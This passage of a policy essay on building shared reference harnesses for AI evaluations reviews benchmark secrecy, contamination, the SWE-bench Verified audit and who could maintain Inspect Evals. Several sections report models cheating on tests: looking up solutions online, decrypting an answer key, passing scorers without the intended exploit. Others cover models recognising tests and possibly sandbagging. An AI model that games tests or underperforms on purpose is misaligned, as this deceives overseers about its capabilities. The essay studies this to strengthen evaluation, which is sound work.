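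They can check even more if evaluators publish their transcripts. The repository of SWE-bench, a public test of software repair, holds records of the runs behind its leaderboard. After users discovered a loophole in the tasks, they used these records to check how much it had affected the results, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

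MLCommons' AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, which is different from measuring what a model can do. Its prompts cover 12 categories, such as violent crime, defamation and indiscriminate weapons. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain that MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 English prompts at random from one pool. Developers can request the practice set, and a tenth of it is public. The official set is confidential. (MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes the public sample as a tenth of the official test instead, in which case part of that test is not secret.)

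The scorer consists of several language models that judge each answer together, and MLCommons also keeps secret which models they are and how it combines their verdicts. Otherwise a developer could tune a chatbot to the scorer and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe.

An outside evaluator can run the practice prompts with an openly available scorer, and MLCommons expects the results to be broadly similar to the official ones. An online practice test uses the secret scorer, but only the official test can produce a grade that can be published under MLCommons' name.

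Having two sets helps detect overfitting. A chatbot tuned to neither set should do about equally well on both. If 5% of such a chatbot's answers are harmful, its rates on the two sets will usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of each other, so a much lower rate on the practice prompts would be suspicious. This comparison would be of little use with the forty invented hacking tasks. Suppose a model always solves 12 of them and never solves the other 28. If the maintainers split the tasks at random into two sets of 20, the model's scores on the two sets will differ by at least 20 percentage points about 30% of the time.

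MLCommons grades each chatbot relative to a reference system, which it builds from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A chatbot is "Good" if its rate of harmful answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's, and "Fair" if between 1.5 and 3 times. The scorer tends to label harmless answers as harmful, but Ghosh and colleagues argue that this error matters less because it also affects the reference's score.

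The scorer's false alarms can still change a grade. Suppose the true rates are 1.6% for a chatbot and 1% for the reference, a ratio of 1.6, which is "Fair". If false alarms add one percentage point to both, the ratio becomes 2.6/2, or 1.3, and the grade rises to "Good". Outsiders can't measure this error because they can't run the scorer on answers they choose. A relative grade would also be unsuitable for a dangerous-capability threshold, since a model that can carry out an attack is no safer because other models can too.

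### AITE's sealed tests

In July 2026 NIST published the road map for its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers never see. Outside organisations supply the data and tasks, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests. The programme started with three tests and results for one model, and NIST (2026) hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks.

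According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the first tests involve controlling quantum dots (641 trials), examining human genetic variants (10,000) and recognising public safety emergencies in images (3,000). None measures a dangerous capability, but the programme is partly meant to use data that should not be distributed publicly, and many dangerous-capability tests would also need such data.

Each test has a public plan and a stated metric, and NIST plans to show scores with their uncertainty on its leaderboard. An outsider can use these to judge whether the metric suits the task, but can't rerun the test or check the answer key for errors. NIST's *FAQs* also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

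A sealed test could replace a laboratory's own evaluation, but it could not show whether the laboratory's harness works. The laboratory would receive NIST's score for its model but could not run its own harness on the same tasks. A reference harness therefore needs at least some tasks that other evaluators can run.

### Models that have trained on the test

Developers collect much of their training data from the public internet, so published tasks and solutions can end up in it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks for up to 15 turns each. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description.

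Newer models may be worse affected. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) cites audits of an agent that stated hidden test requirements nobody had given it in 23% of its attempts. Its predecessor had never done so. The newer agent kept following the requirements even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them.

Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 transparency index that found no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. *CleanScore* (2026) checks for overlap indirectly, by comparing a model's accuracy on the public wording of a question with its accuracy on independently written versions that need the same reasoning and answer. A gap suggests that the model has memorised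 the wording. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the question, because a model that has learned the answer may do well on every version.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) is more reassuring about rankings. Earlier studies found that contamination raised scores by several to twenty percentage points, but the increase was often similar for all models. Even so, an increase of that size can put a model over a fixed threshold.

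Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is. It also gives developers an excuse to dismiss a genuine high score as memorisation.

A model with internet access can also look up published solutions during the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, found that models succeeded this way in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench runs. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes how a model worked out which public web-research test it was taking and obtained the answers. Such cases may have little effect on the total score. Anthropic's correction for unintended solutions lowered one of that model's scores on the test only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

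Keeping tasks secret prevents this kind of lookup but does not fix a faulty scorer. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a hacking test, includes some private tasks. In at least 4.8% of the runs, models passed the scorer's check without exploiting the intended flaw.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to correct faults in the original SWE-bench. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems, three to each problem, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same, because of contamination and because the official scorer rejected correct solutions.

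Each task gives the agent a description of a problem and the code as it was before a human programmer fixed it. The scorer then runs tests that the agent has not seen, including tests that came with the programmer's repair. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests called a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed.
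- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description had not asked for. In one case the original programmer had fixed three bugs together, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The human repair had become a reference implementation without anyone intending it. The tests enforced its accidental features, as in the sorting example.

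The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. If all 82 were unsolvable without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so further gains could easily have come from memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled that a later version of the software had a parameter that the hidden tests required.

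The scorer still had faults after three reviewers per problem and 18 months of public use. If the tasks had been secret, only the people who held them could have done the audit.

Maintainers of a reference harness could regularly review the tasks that strong models keep failing, as OpenAI did. They should also review a sample of successes, because a scorer that accepts wrong answers makes unsolved tasks look solved.

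### Models that recognise a test

A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might behave differently in the two. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from tests and from real use and asked 12 models which were which. They measured the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older models.

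On Cybench, one of the tests, Claude Opus 4.6 classified about 60% of its transcripts as tests with one wording of the researchers' question and at least 95% with another. Because the researchers asked directly, the results are closer to an upper limit on what models notice than to a measure of what they notice unprompted.

There is less agreement about whether recognition changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that a reasoning model's behaviour changes little when the model says it is being tested. But it also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. In a capability test, the danger is that a model will deliberately do badly and look safer than it is. Contamination raises the score, but the two errors may not cancel out.

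Secrecy probably does less to stop models from recognising tests than it does to prevent contamination. A model may recognise a famous task because it has seen it before, but a newly written task with a planted flaw and a secret string still looks artificial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it covered internally distinguished test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) experimented on 37 open models and found that signs of recognition persisted after researchers rewrote the prompts. The maintainers of a reference harness could at least measure how recognisable their tasks are and publish the result with the scores. They could measure this with EvalDetectBench, which works with any test that runs in Inspect.

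### Hazardous tasks and scorers

Publishing some tests would spread dangerous knowledge, and the scorer may be more hazardous than the questions. A question about making a pathogen may reveal little, but a guide for grading the answers has to describe what a correct plan contains. In the invented web server task, by contrast, the scorer only compares two strings, and the server belongs to a company that doesn't exist. A public reference scorer is therefore realistic for many hacking tests but much less so for biological and chemical ones.

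Stored transcripts can be dangerous too, which limits their use as test vectors. A transcript of a successful attack on an invented server is usually safe to release, but one that shows an unpatched flaw in widely used software is not.

### Holding back the real tasks

The maintainers could publish the harness's code with a few harmless sample tasks and keep the real tasks secret. Other laboratories could use the samples to check that their scaffold and sandbox work and that their scorer returns the required verdicts. CAISI suggests that evaluators share transcripts from a representative subset of tasks, and that benchmark developers share solutions only on request. Reviewers who have the solutions are better at spotting runs in which the model took a shortcut.

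But samples chosen because they are harmless can't represent the whole test. MLCommons could draw its practice prompts at random, but the maintainers of a weapons test would have to leave out the most dangerous kinds of task. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether a hidden task had a fault like those in SWE-bench Verified, or whether the maintainers had changed the tasks between testing one model and the next. If the maintainers published a hash of the hidden tasks in advance, an auditor could later check whether the tasks had changed.

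The maintainers should also publish a description of what the hidden tasks cover and leave out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 documented their blind spots.

OpenAI recommends protecting public tasks with passwords and adding marker strings that developers can use to filter the tasks out of their training data. Outsiders cannot directly confirm that a developer has filtered them out.

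### Replacing old tasks

Maintainers can also replace tasks before models learn them. MLCommons has reserve prompts that it can move into AILuminate's official set. Maintainers may need to replace tasks often. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) warns that a benchmark no model had seen when it was created may be partly contaminated a few months later.

Automation could reduce the work of writing new test problems. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), three frontier models were much worse at guessing missing parts of newly generated problems than of existing benchmark problems, which suggests that they had not memorised the new ones. Hacking tasks take more work to produce because each needs a working server and a flaw that someone has confirmed a model can exploit.

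Maintainers can publish a harmless task once they retire it, so that outsiders can check the old scores. They can't publish a weapons task even then, because it is likely to remain hazardous.

Outsiders also can't verify that a new secret set is as hard as the old one. METR's new tasks raised o3's time horizon even when the harness stayed the same. The maintainers could compare the two sets by running a reference model on both, but this would only work for tasks the model sometimes solves.

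### Access for approved evaluators

Another option is to show the real tasks only to evaluators whom some trusted body has approved. They could run their own harnesses on the tasks and carry out audits like OpenAI's. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a version of this for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that claim a model is safe enough:

- If publication is safe, the researchers release everything that others need to rerun the test.
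- If publication is too risky, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material. The public gets a summary, the reasons for any redactions, and a statement of what the reviewers examined.
- If even confidential review is impossible, the researchers may describe the test but may not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. The example is a live test of how much a model helps someone make a weapon.

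The last rule would stop companies from using secrecy to protect a weak test, but it would apply only to conference papers, and companies usually make these claims in their own reports. Government institutes with security-cleared staff might be able to review some tests that an academic panel could not, so the last category could be smaller than the proposal suggests.

Everyone without access would have to trust the approved evaluators, and each person given access would make a leak more likely. Outside evaluations may also leave much of a company's evidence unchecked. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, UK AISI and the research centre CETaS published independent evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that important parts of the company's risk report were still redacted, and that outsiders could not reproduce its safety claims.

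Two approved teams could separately score the same hidden runs and publish how often they disagreed, which would give the public some further evidence. Agreement would suggest that the rules are clear, but not that they are good.

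## Inspect Evals and who would maintain a reference

Whoever publishes a reference harness has to keep repairing it for years, and somebody has to pay for that work. The closest candidate for a reference is Inspect Evals, a public library of more than 120 AI tests. Government institutes use it, but in late 2025 it had money for little more than one full-time worker, and in 2026 its maintainers stopped adding new tests to the code.

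### A framework and a library

Inspect is a general framework that sends tasks to a model, runs the model's commands in a sandbox, calls a scorer and saves a log. UK AISI released it in May 2024 and, according to UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, now develops it with Meridian Labs. Inspect Evals is a collection of tests written for the framework, including Cybench and GPQA, and a different team runs it. Jay, then head of technology and standards for Inspect Evals, called the arrangement "pretty confusing" in a forum comment.

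Two laboratories that use Inspect may share only the framework's general code. METR, for example, runs its own tasks in Inspect. If both laboratories run the Inspect Evals version of Cybench, they also share the tasks, the scorer and the default sandbox.

*Announcing Inspect Evals* (Allaire, 2024) gave the reasons for the library. Many organisations had been writing private versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left nobody to review the code. Tests of agents also took a long time to set up, and the library reduced the setup to a single command.

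Some tests that run in Inspect have more than one version. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals*, the catalogue of these tests, lists SWE-bench Verified twice, once from Inspect Evals and once from another package called Inspect Harbor. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, has 460 tasks in one package and 463 in the other. Inspect Harbor also has two versions of SWE-bench Pro, and only one is described as hiding the code's history and blocking GitHub, where an agent could find the original fix. An evaluator who reports a score only for "SWE-bench Pro in Inspect" therefore leaves out which version they used, which could affect the score.

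### How a test gets into the library

Most benchmarks begin as a research team's own code. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how they and their volunteers rewrote such code for Inspect:

1. A contributor writes a plan that covers the tasks, the scoring and the way to check the result. A project manager reviews it.
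2. The contributor writes the code, with automatic tests for any custom tools and scorers.
3. Someone reads the logs to confirm that a strong model or a person can complete the tasks. This step catches broken tools and shows whether models are cheating.
4. The contributor runs strong models on some or all of the tasks and compares the scores with those from the original code. A gap of more than 5% requires an investigation.

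The investigations are fairly common, because the benchmarks' authors often do not publish the temperature or the exact version of the model they used.

The last step is also weaker than it looks. Contributors are supposed to run the whole benchmark if they can, but because of the cost they often use a random sample, spending at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the data. Suppose a model's published score is 70% and a contributor tests it on 100 random questions. The standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. If the 5% limit means percentage points, a perfectly faithful copy will fail more than a quarter of the time, and a copy with a bug that lowers the model's score by 5 points will pass about half the time.

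For agents, contributors may learn nothing from the comparison, since a model may fail every task in a small sample. They then have to look through the logs for faults they can fix. The library's version of Cybench has a better check for some tasks. It includes scripted solutions that an evaluator can run to confirm that a task is solvable.

Using the original score as the target also means assuming that the original code was right. Abbas and colleagues list "buggy reference implementations" among the obstacles they met. A contributor who copies a bug will match the published score, while one who fixes it may fall outside the limit and have to explain why. The original program therefore serves as a source of expected outputs, the second of the three roles, although few research teams wrote their code for that purpose.

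Abbas and colleagues also chose not to tune prompts or scaffolds for each model, to keep results consistent. They acknowledge that this can favour some models, so anyone testing for dangerous capabilities would have to add the elicitation themselves.

### Version numbers

Every test in the library has a version such as 3-A. Under Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the number goes up when a change, such as a corrected scorer or a reworded prompt, could make new scores incomparable with old ones. The letter changes when users have to call the test differently, so a safety policy could cite only the number.

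Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example from MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests. In February 2026 the maintainers raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes, and the version went from 3-A to 4-B. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o before the change and GPT-5 after it could mistake the effect of the extra time for progress. The guide suggests either rerunning the older model on the new version or installing the old version to test the newer model. Rerunning the older model is impossible if its developer has withdrawn it, and installing the old version brings back any bugs the maintainers have since fixed.

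A score can also change for reasons unrelated to measurement. Inspect Evals' *Cybench* records that the maintainers removed one of Cybench's 40 tasks in March 2026 because of a problem with its copyright licence. Suppose a model had solved 20 of the 40 tasks, or 50%. Its score would now be 20 out of 39 (51.3%) if it had failed the removed task, or 19 out of 39 (48.7%) if it had solved it. If a policy set its threshold for extra safeguards at 50%, removing the task could change whether the model needs them.

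The version number does not cover everything that affects a score. In June 2026 the maintainers let evaluators run Cybench in any type of sandbox and changed only the version's letter. The Docker sandbox gives the model unrestricted internet access, while the Kubernetes one can block chosen sites. CAISI has caught models looking up Cybench solutions online, so two scores from the same version may come from tests with different opportunities to cheat. The library's page names Kubernetes as the default sandbox in one paragraph and Docker in another.

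### Evaluators with the same code

Arcadia Impact (2025), a London organisation that then ran the Inspect Evals library, lists UK AISI, CAISI, METR and the research institute RAND among its users. Some already use the library as an informal reference, running its tests to check that they have set up a new model correctly before a testing exercise, or to see whether an unusual result is plausible.

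Cybench shows how widely one copy of a test can be reused. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, the US institute, CAISI's predecessor, adapted Cybench's public code to Inspect and fixed bugs in some of the tasks. Their report doesn't say which public copy the US institute started from, but Michael Schmatz of UK AISI said in a statement published by Arcadia Impact that CAISI had based its version on the one in Inspect Evals. The network's third joint exercise then used CAISI's code.

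Because these institutes shared code, agreement between their results would be evidence that their computers, settings and connections to the model worked, but hardly any evidence that the tasks and the scorer were right. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central library could spread its errors through the whole field.

CAISI has not treated shared code as binding. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI rewrote a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench in Inspect and used 489 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. It notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of the prompt, scaffold and token limit. On the mathematics tests it used a prompt from Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. To rule out errors in its own set-up, CAISI checked that it could reproduce the scores Z.ai had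 reported on two benchmarks, rather than comparing its results with those from a public harness.

### Who has paid for the library

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a few examples for users of the framework. Its founders (UK AISI, Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute) launched it officially that November. From January 2025, UK AISI paid Arcadia Impact to manage it. By September it had more than 90 tests.

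That month Arcadia Impact appealed to donors for $50,000. It had asked UK AISI to raise its funding from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3. Because of budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax, it got enough for 1.2, or £53,000 for three months. For comparison, UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff of its own. Arcadia estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most bug reports and proposed changes on schedule, and expected to have fewer than 45. Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn, two AI safety researchers who distribute donors' money, provided $20,000 and $10,000 of the total. Both thought that a larger funder should take over.

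The appeal also summarises complaints from users, including six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI. They could not rely on the library's versions of tests, so they did their own checks, and several institutions repeated the same work. Some tests crashed. Others failed silently, which is worse because a model with a badly configured tool still gets a normal-looking score. Updates to third-party software caused both kinds of fault. One update to a Hugging Face package stopped some tests from running, and such updates can also change a test's behaviour without anyone noticing.

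The organisation was asking for money, which gave it a reason to stress such problems but an equal reason to praise its own product. The same appeal includes praise from UK AISI staff, who found the library easy to use and its maintainers quick to respond. The complaints are also specific enough to be credible, and most concern the library's correctness, the quality a reference needs most.

On 8 May 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. The project's *About the Register* explains that keeping everything in one package "was not sustainable". Tests needed conflicting versions of other software, and thorough checks on every submission took more effort than contributors and reviewers could manage. The existing tests stayed in the package. Contributors now keep the code for new tests in their own repositories and add each test to a public register by submitting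 a short file that links to one exact version of the code.

The checks for the register are much lighter. According to Inspect Evals' user guide, a program confirms that the linked version exists and that the name is not already taken. Claude, Anthropic's model, then checks that the code has the parts it needs to run, matches its description and does nothing malicious. A maintainer can overrule Claude's objections. No required step compares the scores with those in the original paper. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* says that the library no longer enforces its old quality standards, though authors can use them to review their own work. A listing therefore identifies a test precisely but does not show that it is correct.

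By late September the maintainers had also restricted changes to the existing tests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the release notes of 23 November, they accept code only from contributors they have approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload the logs, and the maintainers decide how serious the fault is. Outside fixes are still welcome according to the contribution guide, which is probably older than this rule. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating advanced AI, now maintains Inspect Evals.

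The project is still active. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) dates from 25 September, so the version number rose by eight steps in two months. Frequent releases help users who want bugs fixed, but a regulator would need to choose one release and keep to it. The package's listed development status is "beta".

### Java and the power to withhold a test

Anyone may copy Inspect Evals, so a laboratory that disagrees with its maintainers can continue with its own version. But the history of the programming language Java shows that this freedom can be worth little if someone else controls the conformance tests.

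Sun Microsystems, which created Java, set up a committee process in which every standard had a written specification, a reference implementation and a set of conformance tests called the Technology Compatibility Kit. An independent program had to pass the tests before its developers could call it compatible and receive the accompanying rights to the technology. The tests for the main version of Java were not public, and developers needed a licence from Sun to run them.

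In 2005 the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes free software, started an independent version of Java named Harmony. It asked Sun for the test kit in August 2006. Sun offered a licence that limited the kinds of device people could use the tested program on, and Apache could not accept this because its own licence lets people use its software for anything. Apache argued in an open letter in April 2007 that Sun's contract with the committee's members forbade such limits, but Sun did not withdraw them.

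Later that year Sun did offer the tests on easier terms, but only to projects that derived most of their code from its newly opened version of Java. Developers could therefore prove an implementation correct if they had mostly copied the reference, but not if they had written it from the specification. The IETF does the reverse and gives credit only for implementations that do not share code.

Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and kept the restriction. That December, the committee approved the next version of Java over Apache's objections, and Apache resigned from the committee. Harmony closed in 2011 without receiving the kit on terms Apache could accept. Nobody had shown that the program was faulty. Sun had commercial reasons for the limits, since it sold licences for Java on mobile phones. It could enforce them because it controlled the only recognised way to prove compatibility.

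A reference harness could have the same weakness even if all its code were public, as long as some of its tasks were secret. Whoever holds the secret tasks decides which laboratories may run them and on what terms. A laboratory could repair a bad scorer in its own copy of the code, but it would still need the holder's permission to run the secret tasks, and its result would not be the official verdict. The maintainers' founding rules should therefore give every qualified evaluator access on the same terms, including those with independently written harnesses. The rules should also let another organisation take over the secret tasks if the one holding them fails or abuses its position.

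### Four possible maintainers

Four kinds of organisation could maintain a reference harness, and each has a different weakness.

| Maintainer | Money | Speed | Independence from tested companies | Secret tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Public budget, which politicians can cut | Weeks | Sells no models, but often needs companies' consent to test them | Can write and hold its own |
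| Nonprofit | Short contracts and donations | Days, if it has enough staff | Depends on its funders and staff | Only if the owners agree |
| Industry consortium | Members' fees | Fixed rounds | Members may include the tested companies | Can hold them, as MLCommons does |
| Formal standards body | Participants' employers pay for most of the work | Years | Companies help to write the standard | Poorly suited, since it exists to publish |

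A government institute has the clearest advantage on secret tasks. In the o1 test, UK AISI used 47 hacking tasks, 32 of them privately developed, and experts from the US National Security Agency helped review the American transcripts. An institute is also fast enough, since CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 within weeks of the model's release. Its weak point is access to models. CAISI and UK AISI test models before release on a voluntary basis, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), so declaring a company's harness wrong could make that company less willing to cooperate next time.

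Political support can also change. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, thinks support for UK AISI has weakened under the current British government, though it is not a neutral observer, since it has given $100,000 to a group that campaigns to protect the country's work on AI safety. But even when UK AISI had money and used Inspect Evals heavily, it paid for only 1.2 of the 3 staff the maintainers asked for. An institute under pressure to test the next model may keep postponing the upkeep of its tools.

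Nonprofits can be quick and inexpensive. Arcadia Impact estimated that £90,000 would pay for three full-time staff for three months, or about £360,000 a year. A reference for dangerous capabilities would cost more, because its maintainers would have to run expensive models repeatedly and rebuild some tasks independently to check them. The total would still be small for a government or a large AI company.

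The maintainer of a reference would need firmer rules on independence than a general library has. One of the engineers in Arcadia Impact's 2025 team planned to combine a few hours a week on the library with contract work for Anthropic. Arcadia Impact disclosed this, and it is normal in a field with few specialists, but it would be a conflict of interest if the organisation ruled on whether Anthropic's tests were valid. Having Claude review submissions would raise the same problem. Nonprofits also have trouble with secret tasks. Abbas and colleagues found it difficult to get results on private test sets because every owner restricts access in a different way.

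A consortium has steadier funding, and one consortium, MLCommons, has experience with both reference programs and hidden prompts. But AI developers could end up voting on rules that they would all like to be lenient. Giving most votes to governments, insurers and independent evaluators would help, though the consortium might then lose the fees of the companies it outvoted.

Formal standards bodies are the slowest of the possible maintainers. The IETF took about four years to correct a known security flaw in the Opus decoder, and the leading AI models changed completely in that time. Standards bodies' procedures are better suited to text that should change slowly, such as the rules for what a transcript must record and what counts as a success.

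Three organisations could share the work. A standards body could write the scoring rules, a nonprofit with a multi-year contract could maintain the public code, and a government institute could hold the secret tasks and settle disputes. If the code and the written rules conflicted, the rules would take precedence, so the nonprofit could fix bugs without changing the standard. Founders Pledge reports that CAISI has adopted the data format of the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind *Every Eval Ever*, so a government body can already use a shared format that outsiders maintain. A drawback of this arrangement is that repairing a fault in both the code and a secret task would require two organisations to cooperate.

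### What laws and standards require

As of December 2026, neither the EU's rules, nor the main international AI standards, nor US federal law makes a particular evaluation harness normative.

The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act doesn't name any tools, but a European standard could in principle specify a harness. Until a standard is available, developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice. According to Founders Pledge, the EU's AI Office would be able to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026.

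The code calls for reproducible results and for elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what realistic attackers could do. A compulsory scaffold would conflict with the elicitation requirement as soon as someone built a better one, but a reference scorer, or a reference scaffold used as a minimum, would not. The AI Office also depends on outsiders to develop its tests. Founders Pledge directed $700,000 to two nonprofits, FAR.AI and Apart Research, for work on evaluations of how models manipulate people, and both were preparing these evaluations for the Office.

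ISO and IEC have so far concentrated on how organisations work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, such as assessing risks and keeping records, which a company can meet with any harness. Their joint AI committee has also been writing a series, numbered 42119, on methods and processes for testing AI systems. An older standard, ISO/IEC 17025, may be more useful. It covers the competence of testing laboratories in every field and requires them to validate their methods and, where possible, compare their results with other laboratories'. A government could require AI evaluators to meet it without choosing a harness for them, and proficiency tests would let them compare results.

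President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that directs the government to evaluate advanced models for hacking ability before release, with up to 30 days of early access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the tests. Congress is considering three main proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. If one became law, the new regulator would have to decide which results to accept when a company's harness and the government's produced different ones.
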